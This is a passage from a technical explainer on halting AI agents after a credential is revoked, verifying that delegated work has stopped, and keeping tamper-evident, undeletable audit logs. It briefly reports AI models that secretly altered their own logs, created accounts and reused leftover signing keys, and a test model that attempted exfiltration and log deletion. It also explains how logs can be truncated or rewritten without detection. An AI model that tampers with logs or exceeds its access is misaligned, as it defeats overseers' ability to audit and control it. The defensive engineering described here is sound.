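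In at least one test of every framework, a tool kept working after its task was cancelled. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when an ordinary blocking tool was running in a separate thread. Cancelling the task stopped the program from waiting for the thread but didn't stop the thread itself. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped correctly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even this style of tool finished its work after cancellation.

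Time limits gave mixed results. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, an action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI made the program wait past the deadline until the action finished. LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped interruptible tools correctly and rejected time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt. This is inconvenient for developers, but it prevents them from wrongly assuming that a time limit will stop those tools.

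Pausing for human approval can also fail to stop other actions. All five frameworks with pre-action approval paused only the branch that needed it, while another action in the same step went ahead. In 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran alongside the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 independent actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

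How often this happens depends on how often a model requests both actions together. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o did so in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. On a more realistic benchmark, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not occur.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve every action and refuses those from a cancelled task. It prevented every failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan says this result holds only if every action passes through the gate.

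### Checking that all work has stopped

Work that has spread to several services is harder to stop. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the usual signs that work has stopped are misleading. An agent reserves something from an outside provider and queues a message telling a remote worker to complete the reservation. An operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has exited. All three steps succeed, but the message is still in the queue, so the worker can complete the reservation with its own credential.

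Deleting the worker could also stop legitimate work it is doing for someone else. Zhu and Wang instead try to establish whether one authorization, which they call a root, can still cause any change. They use the term "root-scoped quiescence" for the state in which it no longer can. For the night agent, the root could be the grant for tonight's incident.

Anything that lets authority outlast the agent is a carrier. Examples include:

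- sub-agents, running tasks and open sessions
- credentials that the agent created or passed on
- queued messages and automatic retries
- timers and scheduled jobs
- webhooks, which make one service call another when something happens
- reservations and half-finished operations at outside providers.

The issuer gives each root a generation number. To shut down generation 7, the issuer moves to generation 8 and stops creating or extending permissions under generation 7. Existing permissions still work, so each service that can make a protected change must also install a barrier at the point where a change becomes final. The service then refuses any change that relies on generation 7, whether the request comes from the agent, a queue or a scheduled job.

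A service may accept requests that arrive after the issuer's decision but before the service has its barrier, but it must account for each one with a signed receipt. Each service uses the order of events in its own log to decide which requests came before the barrier, because comparing clocks across services would be unreliable.

Messages between services must be tracked separately, because checking each service's queues can miss them. Suppose service P reports that its outgoing queue is empty and then sends a message to service Q, which has reported an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but neither includes the message. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique number and require exactly one final outcome for it: a service accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.

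A verifier then combines the evidence into one of three verdicts:

- *Stopped*: every listed service has a barrier, and the evidence accounts for all carriers, messages and earlier changes.
- *Not stopped*: the evidence shows at least one remaining way to make a change, or a change that the services failed to account for.
- *Cannot tell*: a service is unreachable, or its evidence is missing or contradictory.

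The verifier never changes a result from "cannot tell" to "stopped" just because time has passed. A "stopped" result doesn't mean that all processes have ended or that anyone has undone the earlier changes.

When one authorization ends, a shared worker can continue if another is sufficient on its own. The system must explicitly move the remaining work to that authorization, check it again and keep the permitted operation the same. If the work needs both authorizations, it must stop when either ends.

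Zhu and Wang tested a local implementation on 17 cases, and all 17 matched the outcomes they had registered. The central comparison used the same delayed action with different ways of stopping it:

| Method | Cases | Delayed action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| New generation at the issuer, without a barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| New generation and a barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
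| New generation and a barrier, after a restart or with outdated data in memory | 2 | Refused in both |

A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 deliberately falsified records. The tests isolate the barrier's effect well, but they involved no outside service, and the delayed action only wrote a harmless database record. They show that the procedure worked on the chosen cases, but not that existing cloud services can support it.

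That support is the main difficulty. Each service must be able to list its outstanding work and prove when it installed its barrier. According to Zhu and Wang, the cancellation functions in the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two common standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another, only request that work stop. The verifier would return "cannot tell" for a service that offers only this. The proofs also assume that the organization has listed every service and channel the work could reach, and that no change can bypass the barriers. Forgetting to list a service is more dangerous than a "cannot tell" verdict, because the verifier could return "stopped" while a job there is still waiting to run.

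### Agents that have already used the bad output

Barriers stop work that relies on the revoked authorization, but an agent with its own valid authorization can still act on something the revoked agent wrote. For example, the night agent might record the wrong server as healthy, and another agent might then send customers to it.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, studied this in a test system for controlling a smart home. A planning agent wrote a faulty schedule, an assistant read it, and the error spread through the assistant's memory to its later answers and commands. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, the system had typically carried out seven faulty lamp commands and had 13 more to come. Almost none of those 13 existed yet, so clearing the command queue would not have prevented them.

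Blocking the planner's output after the late alert still let 13 faulty commands through. Shutting down the assistant prevented them but ended its service, and blocking all devices also stopped an unrelated automation agent. Airlock used its record of which agents had read what to find the work affected by the bad schedule. It stopped all the remaining faulty lamp commands and let the automation agent complete all ten of its own commands.

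In its more selective setting, Airlock withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. The assistant could still answer questions, but about 33 of its answers relied on the faulty schedule. That may be acceptable for questions about lamps, but during an outage a wrong answer could lead an engineer to make the faulty change herself.

Stop commands also took time to arrive. At the busiest site, 1% took about 2.3 seconds or longer, enough for an agent making five calls a second to make 11 more. Zhan and colleagues assume that every message and device command passes through their system and that agents don't try to evade it. Airlock raises alerts when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits, but it relies on other tools to detect faulty content and unusual exchanges between agents. If an agent passed on information through an unmonitored channel, that exchange would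 be missing from the record.

### What people need to check by hand

Few organizations have barriers in every service, so after revoking an emergency credential, someone has to look for ways access or work could continue. A good starting point is to compare the current accounts, keys, jobs and permissions with a list saved just before the grant. This can reveal changes the agent made under another identity, which searching the log for the agent's name would miss.

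The team should first find and disable new accounts, like the ones that models created during the Hugging Face break-in, because an account with administrator rights can be used to recreate everything else the team removes. The search should cover service accounts as well as accounts for people. The team should also disable old accounts that someone has reactivated, and keep the records of every account it disables.

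The search for keys should include access tokens, server login keys, and renewal tokens that can obtain new credentials. If the agent could read a signing key or a stored password, the team has to replace it, even if nobody has seen the agent use it. Services also have to stop accepting the old key or password. Otherwise, agents may use a leftover signing key to create new credentials, as they did in the July incident.

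Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they may do nothing for days and often run under their own account. If the night agent schedules a data export for 04:00, the database may run it even though the agent's credential ended at 02:17. Queued messages, automatic retries and webhooks can also trigger work after the credential ends. The team should disable whatever creates the messages before it clears the queue, or the queue will fill again.

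The agent may have changed permissions without creating a new account or key. It might have added an existing user to the administrators' group, made a private folder public, opened a port in the firewall, lengthened the lifetime of future credentials or turned off an approval rule. Someone who knows the system should review these changes individually, since some may be part of the repair and reversing them all could bring the outage back.

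The team should repeat the comparison at least once after the longest normal interval between job runs has passed. If a weekly job recreates a deleted account, a check the morning after the incident will not find it.

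## How hash chains and Merkle trees reveal deleted log entries

After an emergency, a reviewer reads the audit log to decide whether the access was justified, and an engineer uses it to find leftover accounts and jobs. Both may reach the wrong conclusion if someone has secretly changed the log. Some of OpenAI's models tried to secretly change their own message logs in July 2026, and an administrator may have the permissions to succeed.

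A log can lose information in six ways:

- Someone edits an entry.
- Someone removes an entry from the middle.
- Someone truncates the log, which means removing the newest entries and leaving the older ones intact.
- Someone rewrites the log from some point on, so that all the later entries fit the change.
- The log's operator shows different versions to different readers.
- Nobody writes the entry in the first place.

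Cryptography can reveal some of these losses, but it cannot prevent them. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

### Linking each entry to the one before

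In a hash chain, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. If *m*(*i*) is the text of entry *i*, its fingerprint is

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i*−1) || *i* || *m*(*i*)),

where || means joining the pieces end to end and *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. The log stores the number, the text and the fingerprint of each entry. Because *h*(5) depends on *h*(4), which depends on *h*(3), the last fingerprint depends on everything in the log.

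Suppose the night agent's log has five entries, and the third records an override:

| *i* | *m*(*i*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13 Alarm: the database does not respond |
| 2 | 02:14 The issuer grants the agent emergency access |
| 3 | 02:15 The agent overrides the normal rules and reads customer records |
| 4 | 02:16 The agent restarts the database |
| 5 | 02:17 An engineer revokes the credential |

An administrator who wants to hide the override might delete entry 3, but the numbers would then jump from 2 to 4. Renumbering the later entries doesn't hide the deletion, because a reader would compute H(*h*(2) || 3 || *m*(4)) for the restart, while the log still contains the original H(*h*(3) || 4 || *m*(4)). The two values differ, so the reader knows something has changed.

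The administrator could instead delete entries 3 to 5. Entries 1 and 2 would still have correct fingerprints, and nothing in them would show that a third entry existed. The reader would see a valid log that ends with the grant at 02:14.

The administrator could also delete entry 3 and repair the rest of the chain. This means renumbering the restart as entry 3 and the revocation as entry 4, then computing new fingerprints for them in that order. The procedure H is public and the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can do this. The result is a valid chain of four entries. To keep the number at five, the administrator could replace the override with a harmless entry and recompute three fingerprints.

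### What a checkpoint adds

A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's length and fingerprint at one moment. For the night agent's log at 02:17, it would contain the length, 5, and the fingerprint, *h*(5). Someone outside the administrator's control who has a copy can detect both truncation and rewriting, because the truncated log has two entries instead of five, and the rewritten log has either four entries or a different fifth fingerprint. An administrator who has the signing key can sign a new checkpoint to match the altered log, but the reader then has two signed checkpoints that contradict each other.

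A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the operator made it. A checkpoint from 02:14 would contain the number 2 and *h*(2), and both altered logs would still match it. A log's protection therefore depends on who holds its checkpoints and how often the operator makes them. A checkpoint also cannot restore missing entries. If the reader has checkpoints for lengths 2 and 5, and the log fails to match only the second, the change lies somewhere in entries 3 to 5, but the reader cannot recover the original entries from the fingerprints.

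In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a hash chain on a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions. At each of ten positions, they tried one edit and one deletion. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. Changes to the last entry went undetected because each entry stores only its predecessor's fingerprint, so no entry held the last one's fingerprint. They evidently did not recompute the later fingerprints after each change, and an intruder who did so would have escaped detection at every position.

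Their next version grouped the entries into batches of 100 and stored one fingerprint for each batch. This also revealed changes to the last entry. But the 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches, so the last batch was complete. An entry in an unfinished batch would probably lack this protection.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also created ten forks, in which a log splits into two versions that share the same beginning. The chain and the batches revealed none of them, because each version was valid by itself. The verifier detected all ten once it could compare the batches with fingerprints stored on a public blockchain. The chain added little delay, raising the median time to record an action from 6 to 48 microseconds.

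### Keys that protect older entries

A checkpoint helps only after it has left the machine. Forward security protects each entry almost as soon as the machine writes it, even without a network connection. An intruder who takes over the logging machine and finds its current key still cannot forge entries from before the break-in. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the forward security that audit logs need, in the late 1990s.

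Schneier and Kelsey's design uses a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that depends on a secret key as well as on the data. Only someone with the key can compute or check it. Before the log begins, the logging machine shares a random key *A*(1) with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it then takes three steps:

1. It computes the chain fingerprint *h*(*i*).
2. It adds a tag, *z*(*i*) = MAC(*A*(*i*), *h*(*i*)).
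3. It computes the next key, *A*(*i*+1) = H(*A*(*i*)), and erases the old one.

An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds *A*(6). The intruder would need *A*(3) to forge a new entry 3, but nobody can in practice run H backward to recover that key. The trusted machine still has *A*(1), so it can compute every later key and check all five tags.

The design also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*(*i*), so the intruder cannot read the older entries either. This is useful in a hospital, where a log of emergency access can reveal who was ill. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the decryption keys for particular entries without letting the reviewer change those entries.

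An intruder who takes over the machine before it replaces the current key can still alter the newest entry. Schneier and Kelsey also assume that the machine can permanently erase a key. This is hard to guarantee on a cloud server, where a saved snapshot of the machine's memory might contain an old key. The intruder also gets the current key and can write anything into the log from then on.

Forward security therefore offers little protection against an agent that controls the logging machine from the start, because the agent could copy *A*(1) and later forge every entry. It helps more against an agent that breaks into the machine at 02:20 to hide what it did at 02:15.

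A reader also has to check every tag, not just the newest. Schneier and Kelsey write that a correct tag on one fingerprint in effect covers all the earlier entries, since the fingerprint depends on them. But Ma and Tsudik found an attack that passes a check of only the newest tag. Suppose an intruder arrives after entry 3 and finds *A*(4). The intruder edits entry 3, recomputes *h*(3), leaves the old tag in place, and writes entries 4 and 5 with correct tags. The chain and the tag on entry 5 are both valid. Only the tag on entry 3 is wrong, so a reader who checks just the tag on entry 5 will miss the edit.

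### Why truncation needs a further measure

If an intruder arrives after entry 5 and deletes entries 3 to 5, the remaining entries still have correct fingerprints and tags. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice the missing entries the next time the two machines communicated. Ma and Tsudik replied in 2008 that it cannot notice them unless it knows how many entries there should be.

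If logging has to continue, the deletion becomes visible, because the next entry would be number 3 and the intruder does not have *A*(3). But if the log stops at 02:14, it looks like the log of a crashed machine.

Schneier and Kelsey's design includes a closing entry, after which the machine erases its last key. If a log should be closed but has no closing entry, the reader knows something went wrong. This works well for a log that covers one incident, but the general log of an agent's actions may stay open for months.

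Sealed logs in real software can have this weakness too. systemd, which manages services and logs on many Linux computers, can seal its log files so that later tampering should be detectable. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, describes how an attacker can truncate a sealed file in version 253 and then resume sealing it without the integrity check reporting an error. A companion entry, Debian's *CVE-2023-31439*, describes the same result after an attacker changes past events, and lists Debian packages as recent as version 262 as vulnerable. The vendor reportedly denied that either problem was a security vulnerability. An organization that relies on sealed logs could truncate a test copy and see whether its integrity check reports the loss.

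Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to replace the separate tags with one tag that covers the whole log. In simplified form, the tag after entry *i* is

*μ*(*i*) = H(*μ*(*i*−1) || MAC(*A*(*i*), *m*(*i*))).

After each entry, the machine erases the old key, the entry's own MAC and the previous value of *μ*. An intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds only *μ*(5) and the key *A*(6). To cut the log to two entries, the intruder would need *μ*(2), which has been erased and can't be recomputed without the old keys. The truncation is therefore detectable even if nobody outside knows how long the log was. But if a backup contains *μ*(2), the intruder could use it to cut the log back to entry 2 without being detected.

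The intruder could also delete the entire log, including its tag, and claim that it never existed. To prevent this, the logging machine registers the log with the trusted machine before the first entry.

With 32-byte values, Schneier and Kelsey's design adds 64 bytes to every entry, or about 67 MB in a log of 1,048,576 entries. Ma and Tsudik's design saves space by keeping two tags for the whole log, which take 64 bytes in total. A reviewer gets the starting key for one tag and could forge it, but only the trusted machine can check the other, and that check would expose the forgery. However, a reader has to process the whole log to check any one entry, and a failed check doesn't show which entry changed.

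### Proofs about very long logs

An agent that makes five calls a second produces 1,048,576 log entries in about two and a half days. A reviewer should not have to download all of them to confirm that the log still contains a particular override.

A Merkle tree is a tree of fingerprints that allows short proofs about a very long log. Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted it to logs that keep growing in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. The bottom level holds a fingerprint of each entry, H(0 || *m*(*i*)). Each neighboring pair is then combined into one fingerprint, H(1 || left || right), and this repeats at each level until only one, the root, remains. The leading 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of fingerprints as an entry. The operator signs the root and the log's length as a checkpoint.

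An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the operator supplies three fingerprints: the one for entry 4, the common one for entries 1 and 2, and the common one for entries 5 to 8. The reader then works upward:

1. Entry 3 and the fingerprint of entry 4 give the fingerprint for entries 3 and 4.
2. Adding the one for entries 1 and 2 gives the fingerprint for entries 1 to 4.
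3. Adding the one for entries 5 to 8 gives the root.

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log at that position. The proof needs one fingerprint for each level of the tree. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels, so the proof takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes. With a hash chain, the reader would need a fingerprint for every entry between that entry and the checkpoint. For a randomly chosen entry, that is about half the log on average, or nearly 17 MB of fingerprints. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison for a log of 80 million events, a tree proof took about 3 KB and a hash chain proof about 800 MB.

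An inclusion proof applies to only one version of the log, so the operator could include the override in Monday's version and leave it out of Tuesday's. A consistency proof shows that the newer version begins with all the entries of the older one, in the same order.

Suppose the reader has a checkpoint for the first three entries of the night agent's log and another for all five. The operator supplies a combined fingerprint for entries 1 and 2 and separate fingerprints for entries 3, 4 and 5. The reader computes the root of the three-entry log from the first two fingerprints, treating the remaining places as empty, and then computes the root of the five-entry log from all four. If both roots match the checkpoints, the first three entries have not changed. If the operator has removed the override, no set of fingerprints will produce both roots. A consistency proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries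 needs at most 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes.

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it, while Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. Crosby and Wallach's protection depends on auditors who keep requesting proofs, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible. It also depends on programs reporting events correctly.

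Log entries are unprotected if the operator knows that nobody will check the only checkpoint that covers them. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could check a random selection of checkpoints. If they check 5%, an operator who tampers with 50 checkpoints has about an 8% chance of escaping detection, but one who hides a single override has a 95% chance. If emergency access is as rare as it should be, a reviewer can request proofs for every use instead.

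Even regular proofs do not reveal a fork if each reader sees only one version of the log. An operator could show the agent's owner a log that contains the override and show a regulator one that doesn't, with valid proofs for both. The two readers would discover this only if they compared their checkpoints and found that the operator could not produce a consistency proof between them.

Crosby and Wallach's tree also lets an operator prove that a list of entries is complete. The program that reports an event can flag it, for example as break-glass access. Every fingerprint above that entry in the tree then carries the flag, and the root covers all the flags. When a reviewer asks for every flagged entry, the operator returns them along with the fingerprints of the branches that contain none. Removing the flag from a branch to hide a break-glass entry would change the root. The operator can also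 use this method to delete old, unflagged entries to save space and prove that no flagged entry was among them.

Their prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine computed the signatures. Even the lower rate, on 2009 hardware, would be enough for 350 agents making five calls a second. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, notes that Certificate Transparency also relies on such trees. Its public logs of web certificates let a website's owner look for certificates that someone else obtained in the site's name.

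### The aiAuthZ audit chain

*AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents aiAuthZ, a gateway for AI agents that records its decisions in a hash chain. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It adds a row to the log each time it verifies a user's identity or decides on a tool call, including when it refuses.

Each row contains its sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The gateway computes the row's hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's main fields, as in the formula for *h*(*i*). It writes the fields in a standard format, because the same information in a different order would produce a different hash.

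To verify the log, the gateway recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first error it finds. It distinguishes three kinds:

- *A gap in the sequence numbers*, for example when someone deletes row 3.
- *A row that doesn't match its own hash*, for example when someone edits row 3 but leaves its hash unchanged.
- *A row that doesn't match its predecessor*, for example when someone edits row 3 and updates its hash but leaves row 4 unchanged.

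None of these errors appears if someone removes the newest rows or recomputes every row from some point on. Kodathala acknowledges that a rewrite of the whole table is detectable only if a copy of the latest hash exists outside the system. The gateway supplies that hash on request, but someone has to store it elsewhere. The paper's claim that the chain detects deletions by itself is too broad, because the chain does not detect the removal of the newest rows.

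The gateway verifies each user message with a secret key that the user and the gateway share. Kodathala notes that the gateway could therefore produce a valid message by itself. A valid message therefore can't prove to an outsider who distrusts the organization that a particular engineer requested an override. A digital signature from the engineer would provide that proof, but would take longer and require more key management.

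Audit logs often contain personal data that an organization must eventually delete, but deleting a row would break the chain. aiAuthZ encrypts the sensitive content of each row, and the row's hash covers only a fingerprint of that content. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in a new row. The fingerprint stays, so a reader can still verify the chain and see what was decided.

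The remaining fingerprint can still reveal what was deleted. If the content was just a patient's name, anyone with a list of patients could compute the fingerprint of each name and look for a match. The logging system would prevent this if it added a long random value to the content before computing the fingerprint, then deleted that value along with the content.

Clearing the content also does not remove it from old backups, which anyone with the gateway's master key could still decrypt. Destroying the decryption key instead makes every copy unreadable at once. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives a separate key for each event from a key for its batch. They warn that deleting an event's key is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The organization has to destroy or replace the batch key as well. They leave open whether this satisfies European data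 protection law.

An administrator could use redaction to hide misconduct by clearing the content of the override early and calling it routine. The chain would still be valid, but it would show when the redaction happened, and the row would still record the decision. A log for emergency access should therefore keep the agent's identity, the time and the type of action outside the part that an administrator can erase.

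Kodathala, the only author, tested the system himself. In live tests, a model tried to run a forbidden command, read secrets, send data to an outside website and delete the audit log. The gateway refused all four attempts. The refused deletion supports the claim that the gateway can protect the log from an agent, but it is a single case, and the chain played no part in it. Kodathala checked the chain with unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions) that cover edits, deletions and redaction. All 58 of the software's tests passed. The paper reports no detection rate and no test in which someone rewrites the log and compares it with an outside copy.

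A larger test ran eight attacks on 15 models. Among the models that completed all eight tests, the share of attacks they refused on their own ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no attack succeeded. Kodathala notes that this is unsurprising, because the policy denied every tool the attacks needed.

The reported delay was 0.006 to 0.030 milliseconds per decision. The paper says this includes two encrypted database writes, but elsewhere describes it as the time taken to check the policy. The second description is more plausible, since writing to disk usually takes much longer.

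### Which losses each method reveals

A "yes" in the table applies to entries up to the latest checkpoint for the methods with outside checkpoints, and to entries from before the break-in for the forward-secure chain and the single tag. A reader of the forward-secure chain also has to check every tag. aiAuthZ belongs in the first column unless someone stores its latest hash elsewhere. No method in the table reveals an action that nobody recorded, so that problem requires controls outside the log.

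| Loss | Hash chain alone | Hash chain with outside checkpoints | Forward-secure chain | Single tag for the whole log | Merkle tree with outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | Only if later hashes are unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entry removed from the middle | Only if later hashes are unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truncation | No | Yes | Only if the log has to continue or close | Yes | Yes |
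| Rewrite from some point on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different versions for different readers | No | If readers compare checkpoints | No | No | If readers compare checkpoints |
| Entry never written | No | No | No | No | No |

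## How to keep log copies that neither agent nor administrator can remove

A checkpoint can't restore missing log entries. To find out later what the night agent did, an organization also needs a full copy of the log, which it can test against the checkpoint. It has to keep both where neither the agent nor the administrator can reach them.

### Separating emergency rights from rights over the log

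An emergency credential, however broad, should not let its holder delete log entries, shorten their retention period, or turn off logging. Repairs rarely require any of these. The main exception is a full disk, where clearing old logs is often the quickest fix. The agent can do that safely if a complete copy exists elsewhere.

Leaving these rights off the credential isn't enough if the agent can get the same result indirectly. An agent that can change permissions can give itself the right to delete logs, and one that can destroy encryption keys can make an encrypted log unreadable without deleting anything. It is safest to store the log where the emergency credential has no authority.

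In its basic form, control AU-9 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organizations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated people if they detect any of these. Seven enhancements make the control stricter. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* lists which of them the US government requires of the cloud services it uses, for each of three classes from B (least strict) to D (strictest).

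| AU-9 requirement | FedRAMP classes |
|---|---|
| Basic control: protect the logs and raise an alert | B, C, D |
| 1: Write logs to hardware that cannot erase them | None |
| 2: Store logs on a physically different system | D |
| 3: Protect logs with cryptography | D |
| 4: Let only some privileged users manage logging | C, D |
| 5: Require two people to approve moving or deleting logs | None |
| 6: Give some privileged users read-only access | None |
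| 7: Store logs on a different operating system | None |

Enhancement 4 matters most for emergency access. NIST explains that privileged users who are subject to an audit may interfere with logging or change the records. Enhancement 5 protects against a single dishonest administrator, and NIST suggests rotating the duty among several people to make collusion harder. NIST exempts cases where public safety requires an immediate response, but that response would rarely involve deleting a log. No FedRAMP class includes enhancement 5, so a service can meet the strictest class even if one authorized administrator can delete logs alone.

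### Copies in a separate account

The simplest protection is to send each entry to a second cloud account with different administrators. The sending program should have permission to add entries there but not to change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the first account can then stop new entries from arriving but can't remove the old ones.

This requires little beyond storage and some administration. But if the two accounts use the same login system, they may not be fully separate. Someone with Microsoft's Global Administrator role may be able to reset the password of the person who runs the log account and then sign in as that person.

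A second account protects outsiders less than it protects the operator. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, points out that an append-only log in the operator's own domain may reveal tampering, but its readers must still trust the operator. The paper proposes an architecture without testing it, but this point doesn't depend on a test. A hospital can use a second account to protect its log from its agents and most of its staff, but a patient who suspects the hospital itself would still have to trust its claim that the log is complete.

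### Write-once storage

NIST's enhancement 1 means hardware such as recordable discs, which physically cannot erase what they hold. It excludes tapes and drives with a write-protection switch, because someone can flip the switch back. Cloud services offer a software version instead. Amazon's is called S3 Object Lock, and it makes the S3 storage service refuse to delete a file before a chosen date. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, describes two retention modes:

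- In *governance mode*, most users cannot delete the file or change its lock, but a user with a special permission can do both. AWS's web console requests the override by default, so an administrator with this permission can delete a locked file as easily as any other.
- In *compliance mode*, no user can delete the file, overwrite it or shorten its retention period. This includes the root user, who otherwise controls the whole account. The only way to remove the file early is to delete the AWS account.

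Governance mode can protect the log from an agent that lacks permission to bypass it, but protecting the log from the administrator requires compliance mode. Closing the account can delete the log even in compliance mode, so the people who can close it should have no part in emergency repairs.

Even in compliance mode, a locked file can seem to disappear. If someone sends an ordinary delete request, S3 reports success and puts a deletion marker on top of the file. The locked version still exists, but a reviewer who looks only at current files won't see it. Someone can also upload a false log under the same name, which then becomes the current version. A reviewer therefore has to list all versions of each file.

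The retention period also needs protection. A program that uploads a file can override the default period, so an intruder who controls the program could upload a log that is locked for only one day. The organization can prevent this with a storage policy that sets a minimum period. Anyone with permission to set retention can also extend it, and in compliance mode nobody can undo the extension, so an agent with that permission could leave a hospital storing patients' data for decades.

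AWS also offers legal holds, which lock a file until someone removes the hold. They are useful when nobody knows how long an investigation will last, but any user with the relevant permission can remove one. A legal hold should therefore supplement a compliance-mode retention period, not replace it.

Customers have to trust Amazon to enforce S3 Object Lock, and they pay for storage until the lock ends. Object Lock protects only files that have reached S3, so log entries still waiting on the agent's machine are unprotected.

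### Signed digests

An organization can also have its cloud provider sign hashes, or fingerprints, of its log files. AWS's CloudTrail service records requests to a customer's AWS account, such as a request to restart a database. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an option that makes CloudTrail hash every log file it delivers and deliver a signed digest every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and hashes of the past hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest.

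The customer's administrator can delete a log file but cannot forge a digest that omits it, because Amazon holds the signing key. Deleting the digest too leaves a detectable gap, because the next digest contains the deleted one's signature. The digests can also show that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period, so a reader can tell whether logs were deleted or never delivered.

AWS provides a command that checks the newest digest in a chosen period and then works backward. If someone has deleted the last few digests along with their log files, everything that remains may still be valid, so whoever runs the command should also check that the newest digest is as recent as it ought to be. The digests need Object Lock as much as the logs do, because an administrator may be able to empty the S3 bucket that stores them.

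CloudTrail records the agent's requests to AWS, but commands run inside the database need a separate log. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that anyone reading CloudTrail's logs also has to trust AWS. That trust is reasonable when a company investigates its own agent, but not when the dispute is with AWS.

### Independent witnesses

Anchoring means placing a checkpoint with a party that the log's operator does not control. A witness is such a party, and it signs a new checkpoint only after checking the operator's consistency proof against the version it last signed. Witnesses see only fingerprints and lengths, so a hospital can use outside witnesses without showing them patients' data.

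With several witnesses, readers can accept a checkpoint only if at least *k* of the *n* witnesses have signed it. An operator who wants to show different logs to different readers then needs *k* signatures on each. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting versions, so at least

2*k* − *n*

witnesses have to cheat. With five witnesses and *k* = 3, one dishonest witness is enough. With *k* = 4, the operator needs three, but the log can then get no new checkpoints if two witnesses are offline. Emergencies make this more likely, so an organization should choose witnesses that don't depend on its own network.

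Five witnesses that one administrator controls give no more protection than a single witness. Brömme raises the same concern about splitting a signing key among several holders, who may all work in the same compromised environment.

The main difficulty with witnesses is finding organizations willing to run them reliably. Witnesses also don't store the log entries, so they can't replace a full copy. A timestamping authority is easier to arrange. It signs a fingerprint of the log together with the time, but it doesn't check that each new version of the log continues the previous one.

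### Public blockchains and Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, whose hash chain Bindschaedler and colleagues tested on a synthetic log, also publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain. A public blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together, and once they have agreed on an entry, nobody can in practice rewrite it.

For each action, the recorder stores the proposed tool call, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also stores the material the agent had read, the software versions it was using and the identity of the agent that had delegated the task. A reviewer who can't question the agent afterward needs these details. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

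If *M*(*t*) is the fingerprint of batch *t* of the agent's actions, the recorder links the batches in this way:

*R*(*t*) = H(*M*(*t*) || *R*(*t*−1)).

Only *R*(*t*) and a pointer to the previous value go onto the blockchain, while the entries stay in the organization's own storage. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer follows from the ones before it.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. It therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper describes roughly the full totals as the added amount. About one action in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Most of the data was synthetic, though a replay of 38 actions by a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.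 The delay would be hard to notice in a tool call that takes a second.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost by publishing 100 checkpoints on a test network and measuring the processing each required. They converted this into dollars using assumed prices for Ethereum and for a cheaper network built on top of it. The table shows the cost of recording 100,000 actions at one action a second.

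| Actions per checkpoint | Time between checkpoints | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
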